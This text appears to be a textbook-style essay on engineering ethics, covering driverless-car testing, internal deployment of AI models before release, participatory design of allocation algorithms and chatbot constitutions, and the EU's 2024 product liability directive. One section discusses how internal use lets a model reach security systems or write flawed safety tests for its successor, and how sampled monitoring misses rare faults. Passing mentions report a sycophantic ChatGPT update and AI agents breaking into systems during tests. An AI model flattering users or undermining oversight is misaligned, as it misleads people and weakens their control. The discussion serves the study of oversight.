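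Engineers who ride in their own company's cars can learn very little about fatal crashes, because these are too rare. American roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, since the upper limit on the death rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of miles. If 500 employees each rode 20 miles on 250 days a year, they would cover 2.5 million miles a year and need 120 years.

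Unlike cyclists and pedestrians, an employee in the car has agreed to the ride and is protected by a seat belt and airbags. When Uber's test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the safety driver inside was unhurt. Lin's principle therefore requires more than self-testing. He suggested that a car might reasonably put a cyclist's safety above that of the people inside it. Engineers would have to design the car to do so, since putting an employee in the back seat doesn't shift any risk away from the cyclist.

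A company testing driverless cars cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, and a pedestrian who wants to withdraw from the experiment would have to stay off the streets. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, explains why the medical model of consent fits new technology badly. Patients seldom question the aim of curing people, but the public often doubts whether it needs a new technology. Opponents of masts for 3G phones, for example, called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Asveld recommends a procedure that also discusses the technology's purpose but gives each individual less power than a patient has. By this standard, San Franciscans should have had a say in whether their city should have driverless cars, though no single resident should have had a veto.

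It is unclear which public body should give approval. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco, over the objections of city officials. The commission had the legal authority, but the people who had to share the streets with the cars had elected the city's leaders to look after those streets.

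That October another driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her as well, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Employees could have taken any number of rides without discovering this fault, because it appeared only when a person was under the car. Trials with dummies on a closed track would have been more likely to reveal it. The regulator at least had the power to stop the experiment, as van de Poel's conditions require.

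### AI models that employees use first

AI companies also use new models internally before they release them. Their employees are good at recognising odd behaviour and can report it to the people who train the model. OpenAI's expert testers, for instance, sensed that something was wrong with the April 2025 ChatGPT update before its public release. A company can also withdraw a faulty model much more easily from a few thousand employees than from hundreds of millions of customers.

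Like other people who test a product on themselves, these employees differ from its users. Many of them write software, and few are lonely teenagers. They may also prefer a model that does the task without delay, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos 5.

*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI that employers introduce at work. On this view, an AI company's own staff are subjects of an experiment and should know its risks and be able to withdraw. Withdrawing may be difficult for an engineer whose whole team does its work with the new model.

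The wrist brace could hurt only the people who wore it. An AI model used inside a company may have access to the company's code, its security systems and the internet, so a mistake can harm outsiders even though the model is not on sale. The model can also help build its successor. If an engineer lets it write a safety test for the next model and nobody notices a flaw in the test, the public may be affected even if the company never releases the first model.

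Internal use therefore protects the public when the company limits what the model can reach, starts with a few employees, checks what the model does and can switch it off. It creates risk when employees give the model powers that no customer would have, or rely on its work faster than anyone can check it. Companies have a strong incentive to do both, because a powerful model is most valuable to them for doing research. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the evaluator METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

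### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would slow this process. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began using a new frontier model internally, and the government could block that use, as it could block a commercial release. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

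Anthropic adopted a shorter wait. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at improving later models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow. The Straits Times saw the difference between 14 days and his recommendation as a sign of the pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

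Amodei wants waiting periods mainly to stop AI from improving itself too quickly for people to control. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much delay they would add. A company that applied the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Lifland thought the shorter wait was worth having, partly as practice, but wanted a much longer one.

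The wait could also serve as a safety test if people use the time to look for faults. Suppose 1,000 employees each give the new model ten ordinary tasks a day. In 14 days they will give it 140,000 tasks, and a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks will occur about 14 times. But somebody still has to notice the fault. If reviewers read a random 1% of the records, they have only about a 13% chance of seeing even one of the 14 cases, and they might not recognise it as a fault.

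Employees who spend the two weeks on other work also cannot learn how the model behaves as an AI researcher, the use the wait postpones. Anthropic could find out by giving the model copies of old research problems in a sealed environment and discarding the results, though this would be more like trying the brace on a dummy than on an engineer's wrist.

Two weeks of testing would achieve little if the company had already decided to go ahead afterwards. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one model, which shows that it can hold back a model even from its own staff. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can shorten it. Under Amodei's proposal, a government agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland supports giving the government power over internal use too, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits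 of their own work in the public interest.

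## A food-rescue program designed with the people it serves

In participatory design, the people who will use a system or feel its effects help decide what it should do, whereas a company that tries a product on its own staff still makes that decision alone. Researchers in Scandinavia began participatory design in the 1960s by involving workers in planning their own jobs, and designers have since used it for workplaces, healthcare and robots. More recently, they have used it for software that divides resources among people.

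Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, mention what can happen without community participation. Boston commissioned software to make school start times fairer, but the developers overlooked things that mattered to the community. Residents pushed back, and the city never adopted the software.

Over a year, Lee and colleagues built a program with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers call the charity when they have food that is about to expire. A dispatcher chooses an organisation, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and tended to choose organisations that came easily to mind, so 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to reduce the dispatchers' work and share the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how much extra driving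 a fairer distribution was worth. Engineers cannot calculate that, and the volunteers may well disagree with the people waiting for food.

### Turning choices into a model

The study began with 23 participants: three charity staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. The other eight dropped out after the first one or two because their jobs or schedules changed.

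Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions by choosing which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients' descriptions included travel time, the poverty rate in the area, the number of people the organisation served and the weeks since its last donation. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might have triggered assumptions about the clients' race, sex or age.

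A learning procedure then estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a volunteer's answers suggest a weight of 0.6 for poverty and −0.4 for travel time, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant shelter in a poor area (poverty 0.8, travel 0.5) scores

0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.28,

while a nearby pantry in a richer area (poverty 0.3, travel 0.1) scores 0.14, so her model prefers the shelter. People don't always answer consistently, so the procedure assumes some random variation and looks for the weights that fit the answers best.

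Participants could also write their own rules by giving points to each factor. In a later session, a researcher showed them the rule-based model and the learned model without saying which was which, went through the cases where the two disagreed, and asked which one represented them better. Ten of the 15 chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his rules even though they matched 76% of his answers to new questions and the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than a series of individual cases.

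The same person could also express different views under the two methods. One staff member's rules favoured poor areas, but when she compared pairs of recipients she thought of daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. Engineers who let the public decide therefore still influence the answer by how they ask. But these participants saw the general rule that their choices implied and could reject it, unlike the ChatGPT users whose thumbs-up ratings became training data.

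### How the models vote

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the available recipients. The program combines these rankings with the Borda rule, a voting method in which the first of *m* recipients in a ranking gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The recipient with the most points in total ranks first.

Suppose a dispatcher, a charity director and a volunteer each rank three recipients. The dispatcher ranks the shelter first, then the pantry, then the after-school club. The director's order is pantry, club, shelter, and the volunteer's is club, pantry, shelter.

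| Recipient | Dispatcher | Director | Volunteer | Total with equal votes | Total with weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 113 |
| Club | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 62 |
| Shelter | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 92 |

Each person has a different favourite, so counting only first choices would have produced a three-way tie. The pantry wins because nobody ranks it last.

The last column uses the weights from Pittsburgh. All but one of the participants thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave the staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. If the three people in the example represent their groups and the donors don't vote, the pantry gets 46 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 1 = 113 points. The weights move the dispatcher's favourite from last place to second.

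The weights were less equal for individuals, because each group's share was divided among its members. Each of the three staff members had about 15 votes in 100, while each recipient organisation had three. The participants gave the staff more weight because they knew the whole operation. Still, the staff's organisation, which was supposed to be sharing its power, kept nearly half the vote, and one of its dispatchers also makes the final choice from the program's top 12 suggestions.

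Lee and colleagues seem too confident in thinking it virtually impossible for participants to benefit by misreporting their preferences. They reason that one model affects many decisions that nobody can predict, but the manager of a large pantry doesn't need to predict any particular decision to know that giving size a heavy weight will help large pantries.

### What changed in the allocations

The researchers ran the program on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its first choices with what the dispatchers had done.

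| Measure | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per recipient (0 is perfect equality, 100 means that one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

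The program spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas. The charity had feared that distributing food more fairly would mean more driving, but on these figures, trips were slightly shorter.

However, the program was tested in a simulation, where its task was easier than the dispatchers'. It accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepted, but it never had to find a volunteer or deal with a pantry that refused a donation. The study also doesn't show that participation caused the improvement. A program that chose recipients at random scored 32 on the Gini index, which is even more equal, though it did not favour poor areas. An engineer working alone might have thought to count the weeks since each recipient's last donation and done about as well. To separate the effect of participation from the effect of using any program at all, the researchers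 would have needed a second program designed without the participants.

### What changed in people's views

Lee and colleagues have better evidence about how taking part affected people. Every participant said that including several groups made the program seem fairer and more trustworthy. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had found the decisions so difficult. The staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations, and that volunteers minded long drives less than the staff had assumed.

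One volunteer came to trust the charity less when she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. Her reaction is a useful result, because a process meant to inform people should be able to lower their trust as well as raise it.

These opinions come from interviews by the team that built the program, and people who found the exercise pointless were probably less likely to stay for a year. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects*, the researchers are now studying how to extend the method to more communities without neglecting local interests.

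### A thousand Americans and a chatbot's principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried something similar with a language model. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a grading model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic's employees had compiled the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of having 1,002 American adults write one instead.

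The participants were representative of the country in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, and the participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements.

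Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. To choose among these statements, the researchers scored each one by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose the larger group contains 80% of the participants and 95% of it agrees with a statement, while only 40% of the smaller group does. Overall agreement is 84%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the smaller group could keep the statement out.

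The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, for example to choose the most respectful response. About half the ideas in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues trained two models with different constitutions but the same data, settings and number of training steps, so the constitutions should explain any difference between the models. The food-rescue study had no such comparison.

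| Test | Model with the public's principles | Model with Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 points | 22 points |

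Using the public's principles did not reduce the model's ability, and it somewhat reduced bias, especially about disability. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the same experiment, calls the difference in bias "clear but small". The post reports no significant difference in harmlessness, while the paper describes the 22-point gap as only just significant. Either way, the gap is small, because a 22-point lead means winning about 53 comparisons in 100.

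The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same questions, some of which had little to do with the public's principles, and Anthropic thinks this was probably a mistake. The experiment shows that a company can let the public write a model's constitution without making the model worse, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model followed the public's principles.

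### Projects of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published four months after an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

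The 80% figure depends partly on the ranking model. OpenAI admits that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules, which may have made them look more popular than they were. The company then adopted some of the changes drawn from the survey, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant.

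*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a project for dividing a public budget, gave its participants more control. A committee of citizens set some of the numbers in the budget formula before anyone ran it. Each participant later received a "voting receipt" that listed how their share of the money was spent under the formula. Such a receipt measures influence much more directly than asking people whether they felt heard.

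*Participatory AI* (2025) compares several case studies and concludes that involving participants early prevents expensive mistakes. In one case, Wikinsert, the participants rejected automation and the developers did not build it. The participants briefly acted as gatekeepers, which is rare in this field. The claim about expense is plausible, but the cost of an unbuilt feature is hard to measure.

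*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory projects from around the world, including only those with a documented way for outsiders to influence decisions. Outsiders most often helped define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and seldom helped develop or train the model. Some newer methods let many people contribute parts of a model, but in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026), the researchers assembled and ran the result themselves, so the contributors did not govern it.

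### Consultation without power

Critics of participation have complained for decades that institutions ask people for their views and then do what they had already planned. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described a ladder of participation, with token consultation on its middle rungs and real control at the top. Recent critics speak of "participation-washing".

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a program that scores reports of child abuse and neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines the county's documents, which describe community engagement as a priority and mention six meetings about the project. The outside "stakeholders" they name are mostly professionals, such as service providers, foundations and a family court judge. No official document shows that the county considered, or even rejected, the concerns that researchers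 heard from affected families.

A later evaluation of Allegheny County's program checked its accuracy and racial disparities, but not whether the county should treat poverty as a sign of risk at all. In the food-rescue program, poverty brings a neighbourhood more food, so poor people had less reason to object to it. In Allegheny County, poverty makes a family more likely to be investigated. Those families had much more reason to want a say, but they seem to have had the least influence.

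One reply is to involve people before the important decisions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that residents should have an enforceable right to take part when a city commissions or buys a system, not just a chance to comment once it is running. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links each person's contribution to the change it produced. The ledger would show when a consultation changed nothing, but that alone would not force the city to change its decision.

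By this standard, Anthropic's experiment gave its participants little power. The public wrote a list of principles, and Anthropic chose which to use. The company later added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### Who was missing

All but one of the 23 people in Pittsburgh were white. Of the 16 who answered questions about their background, 14 had a university degree. The people who eat the food had no representatives except the staff of the organisations that feed them. Lee and colleagues explain that the recipients knew little about how food rescue worked, and that the charity had no contact details for them. The researchers planned to recruit more widely later.

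Those reasons are practical, but people who rely on a pantry can know that it is empty on Fridays without understanding dispatching. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) argues more generally that people harmed by a system understand it in ways that others do not. Pantry staff may know their clients well and still have interests of their own, such as receiving donations that are easy to store.

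Anthropic's sample was much larger but excluded anyone who had neither discussed generative AI with friends or family nor read news about it. In a pilot without this filter, people had been confused and written off-topic statements. The filter made the exercise workable but left out people who might be affected by a chatbot without ever having thought about it. A longer introduction to the subject would have been fairer but more expensive.

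### When the majority decides

Even a perfectly representative group can outvote the people who have most to lose. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, show how badly this can go when engineers average people's weights, as they often do. Suppose that 60% of people want one set of weights and 40% want exactly the opposite. If the majority's weights are *w*, the average is

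0.6*w* + 0.4(−*w*) = 0.2*w*.

Multiplying every weight by 0.2 does not change the recipients' ranking, so the majority gets its way in every decision, no matter how long the program runs.

Baharav and colleagues propose averaging the directions of the weights instead. Pictured as arrows, the two groups' sets of weights point 180 degrees apart. The new rule produces an arrow 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's. Under certain assumptions about the recipients, the program's choice between two recipients matches the majority's in 60% of comparisons and the minority's in 40%.

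Researchers tested several rules for combining the preferences of 19 people from the food-rescue study. The choice of rule made almost no difference because those people largely agreed. When the researchers selected samples with sharply opposed views, the ordinary average and the Borda rule often gave some voters less than their proportional share. The voting method in Pittsburgh therefore worked well partly because the participants' views were so similar, and it might work less well if the clients joined.

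A proportional rule still protects people according to their number rather than the danger they face. If 5% of the people a system affects face nearly all of the risk, the rule guarantees them agreement in only 5% of comparisons. Anthropic's method gives a minority a veto only if its opinions are distinctive enough for Polis to identify it as a group. The method also drops the most divisive questions. Statements that put the common good above individual liberty failed to make the list, as did statements that put liberty first, which left Anthropic to decide how its model should handle such conflicts.

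Some protections should therefore not depend on a vote. Lee and colleagues suggest using principles that everyone could accept to limit what participants can decide. For example, a food-rescue program might guarantee every eligible pantry a monthly delivery and let the participants decide the rest.

### Whether users inherit the responsibility

Some philosophers would give owners of driverless cars direct control over moral choices through "ethics settings". An owner might tell the car to minimise emissions, or to prioritise its passengers when a crash is unavoidable. Supporters argue that this respects the owner's autonomy. They also argue that it narrows the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because the car's behaviour in a crash would depend partly on what a person had chosen to protect and not only on an unpredictable learning system.

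The setting would make owners responsible for their choice. Someone who chose to protect herself whatever the harm to pedestrians could not say afterwards that the car had decided. But the pedestrians she put at risk would have had no say in that choice. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 for one compulsory setting for everybody, because owners who are free to choose will tend to protect themselves, and if they all do so, the roads may become more dangerous for everyone. A compromise would let owners choose within limits that rule out settings that discriminate by race or sex.

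Ethics settings would not relieve engineers of responsibility either. Engineers would still decide which options existed, how the car carried them out and which one applied by default. An owner can also answer only for what she could understand. Even with a setting as clearly named as "Protect passengers", she cannot know how much extra risk it creates for a cyclist unless the maker has measured that risk and told her.

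In Pittsburgh, the participants said they felt responsible when they made choices and assigned scores. Suppose the program went into use and one small pantry received nothing for three months. A volunteer whose model favoured short drives could fairly be asked to explain that preference. But her model carried only about 3% of the vote, she could not see how it would combine with 22 others, and she had no power to stop the program. The charity chose whom to invite and accepted the weights, and the engineers chose the factors and the voting rule. Both could have checked each month for pantries that received nothing.

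A company shares a decision when it gives people enough information and power to change the outcome, and it still answers for its own part. If it keeps the important choices and later points out that users were consulted, it is merely passing on the blame. Microsoft came close to this when it blamed users for corrupting Tay, although they had never agreed to help design it. Involving 23 participants can increase the number of people who must give reasons, but under the Rules of Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, it does not reduce the engineers' duty to do so.

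## The European product liability law that applies from December 2026

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer must pay compensation when a defective machine injures someone, even if the company took all reasonable care. The directive covers products that reach the EU market or go into use there after December 8, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that also required no proof of fault but was written when most products were physical goods.

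Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was a product, as Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) names software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and programs that run on a company's own servers. A preamble does not bind courts, but they use it to interpret the articles. OpenAI's argument in the American lawsuits, that ChatGPT is a service, would therefore be much harder to make in Europe. The company could still argue that a chatbot's words are information, which the preamble does not treat as a product.

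Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any business. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for that product.

### Which losses the maker pays for

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. Article 6 covers death and injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health. It also covers the loss of data not used for work and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work. The maker must also pay for financial losses that result from any of these, such as income lost through an injury. The directive does not cover other financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, though other laws may help the victim.

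The table applies this list to earlier examples, as if each product had reached the European market after December 8, 2026.

| What happened | Would the maker have to pay under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A learning lift stranded an executive, who lost business | No, because he lost only money |
| A robot dog ran into a child and injured him | Yes, if the dog was defective |
| A thermostat copied a guest's habits, and a frail parent fell ill | Yes, if the thermostat was defective |
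| Microsoft's chatbot Tay insulted a game developer | Only if Tay was defective and the insult caused a medically recognised injury |
| AI agents broke into companies' systems during tests | No, because companies cannot claim |

If the lift had also injured the executive, its maker would have to compensate him for his medical bills and the income he lost through the injury, but still not for the meeting he missed while waiting.

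The directive's exclusion of lost money matters more for AI agents that handle people's finances. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, whose contract leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes. Companies cannot use a contract to limit their liability under the directive, but JPMorgan doesn't need to, because the directive doesn't cover these losses. If an agent injured someone, a firm that sold it under its own brand would count as its manufacturer, even if another company had built it.

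### Whether learned behaviour is a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at what the general public may expect, not what the particular victim expected. They also consider how people will foreseeably use the product, what its intended users need, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product.

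The preamble states more directly that a company that builds a machine capable of unexpected behaviour should still be liable for any harm that follows. Matthias thought it unjust to hold a maker responsible for behaviour that nobody could predict. The lawmakers treated the capacity for unexpected behaviour as part of the design, so they could require the maker to pay for the harm without disagreeing with Matthias about blame.

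Under Article 7, learning is only one of the circumstances a court must weigh in deciding whether a product is defective. This supports a narrower reading of the preamble, which, taken literally, might make any unexpected behaviour that causes harm a defect. Suppose a driverless car learns to brake early in the rain and so avoids many collisions, but once brakes where no human driver would, and the car behind hits it. The car may still have been as safe as the public was entitled to expect.

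The robot dog is an easier case because its makers sell it to households, many with small children, so buyers can reasonably expect it not to gallop indoors. A warning in the manual that the dog learns would not be enough, because a maker cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Matthias gave manuals a much larger role in deciding who was responsible. If a rival later sold a dog with a speed limit, that alone would not prove the first dog defective, but the parents could argue that any robot dog for the home should have a speed limit.

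### How long a maker stays responsible

A maker can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This would cover many defects in adaptive machines, because they may learn harmful behaviour after they are sold. Article 11 therefore removes the defence if the defect comes from software within the maker's control, which includes machine-learning algorithms according to the preamble. Under Article 4, a maker keeps control as long as it can supply updates. So if a robot dog was harmless when sold but later learned to gallop indoors, its maker cannot use this defence if it could still update the software.

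The same rule applies if the defect is the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not require companies to supply updates, but a company that stops supplying them may have to pay for the injuries that follow. If the maker sends an update and the owner negligently fails to install it, a court can reduce or refuse the owner's compensation.

The law is less clear about what happens when a company ends support altogether, as Google did in 2025 for its oldest learning thermostats. Those are too old for the new law to cover, but a company that did the same to a thermostat sold in 2027 might argue that it could no longer supply updates because it had closed the necessary servers. Accepting this argument would let companies end their liability by ending support, so courts would do better to distinguish companies that are unable to send updates from those that have decided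 not to.

There are also fixed time limits. An injured person has three years to sue after learning, or after they should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A "substantial modification" starts a new ten-year period, and the preamble accepts that an AI system's continuous learning can amount to one. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, the change must do two things:

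- alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee;
- create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

Suppose a family buys a newly released robot dog in March 2027. The period for claims would normally end in March 2037. If in 2032 the dog learned by itself to open doors and carry objects downstairs, and nobody had foreseen this, the period could run until 2042. If the maker's engineers had listed the possibility in their risk assessment, the period would still end in 2037. The maker therefore benefits a little from foreseeing the behaviour, but the risk assessment would also be evidence that it knew of the danger.

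### What an injured family must prove

The family must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the maker holds the training records and test results. If the family can show that their claim is plausible, Article 9 lets the court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also order the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

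Under Article 10, courts must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused any damage typical of its kind.

Another presumption helps when a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. The family then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The preamble lists machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the family does not have to explain how the system works. The directive gives no percentages, but suppose a court normally wants to be 90% sure and the family's expert can make it only 60% sure that the dog was unsafe. The family would normally lose, but with the presumption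 they would win unless the maker proved otherwise, which would be hard if it had kept poor records.

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm alert, the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties". This wording may help claimants further, but judges may have to decide whether it is allowed, because the directive generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

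### The defence that nobody could have known

A maker can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if the company did not have it. Microsoft said it had not foreseen the attack on Tay, but that would not help it under this test, since researchers already knew that people abuse chatbots. If a maker keeps control of its product through updates, courts are also likely to consider scientific discoveries made after the sale.

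This defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have predicted the accident, so it suits Matthias's unpredictable machines less well than it seems to. If the robot dog's maker had put 20 of the dogs in furnished flats for a month, it might well have seen some start to run.

A large neural network that fails only when several rare conditions coincide is harder to judge. Testers could have found the fault if they had known where to look. If that makes the fault discoverable, the defence will almost never work for learning software, but otherwise the makers of the least understood systems will have the best protection. A sensible compromise would be to ask whether the best testing methods of the time, used on a realistic scale, would probably have found the fault.

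The result may also depend on the country, so the maker of the same robot dog might be liable in Finland but not in Germany. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

### Which countries have adopted it

A directive sets goals that each member state must meet by passing its own laws. The deadline for this one is December 9, 2026. In August, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished and 12 other states had draft laws. Seven more had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

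Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, and it appeared in the official gazette on October 27, according to Januschewsky. That means at least four of the 27 states have finished, and others may have done so since August. Austria published a draft, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on December 4, so it will almost certainly be late.

If a state is late in adopting the directive into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. The courts must apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app of his own, advises Austrian developers to prepare as if the new rules already applied.

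As first published, the new directive covered products launched after December 9, 2026, and the old one covered only those launched before that date. Neither covered products launched on December 9 itself, a mistake the EU corrected in May 2026.

### Dividing responsibility for a Tesla crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and crashed into a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

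In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums Tesla was ordered to pay, from which the total losses can be calculated.

| Award | Total loss | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
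| Punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla | none | $200 million |
| Total | about $129 million | $242.6 million |

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, lists the case as pending in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). On July 9, the Chamber and its allies asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry.

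Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief the same day. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if calculated on Tesla's share of the compensation.

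Under Article 13 of the European directive, courts may not reduce a maker's liability because a third party also contributed to the damage. If the car was defective, Tesla would therefore owe the couple full compensation despite the driver's carelessness, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver, McGee, under national law. McGee's inattention would not necessarily show that the car was safe, because the preamble treats a user's lack of concentration as foreseeable. But European courts usually award much less for such injuries, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages, so Tesla would probably have paid far less.

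Article 13 is fairer to bystanders than dividing the compensation by percentages, which leaves blameless victims without full compensation if the driver cannot pay his share. But Article 13 is harder on a maker whose defect played only a small part, and the drivers who contributed most may never have to pay if the maker does not seek repayment from them.

The fault of the injured person, or of anyone for whom that person is responsible, can still reduce the compensation. If parents carelessly leave a small child alone with the robot dog, their fault should not reduce the child's compensation, because the child is not responsible for them.

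### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

Product liability applies only after someone has been harmed, but most new medical devices that carry significant risk need permission before they go on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally also authorise changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This works badly for AI software that its makers want to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve planned changes together with the device.

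The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the agreed procedure.

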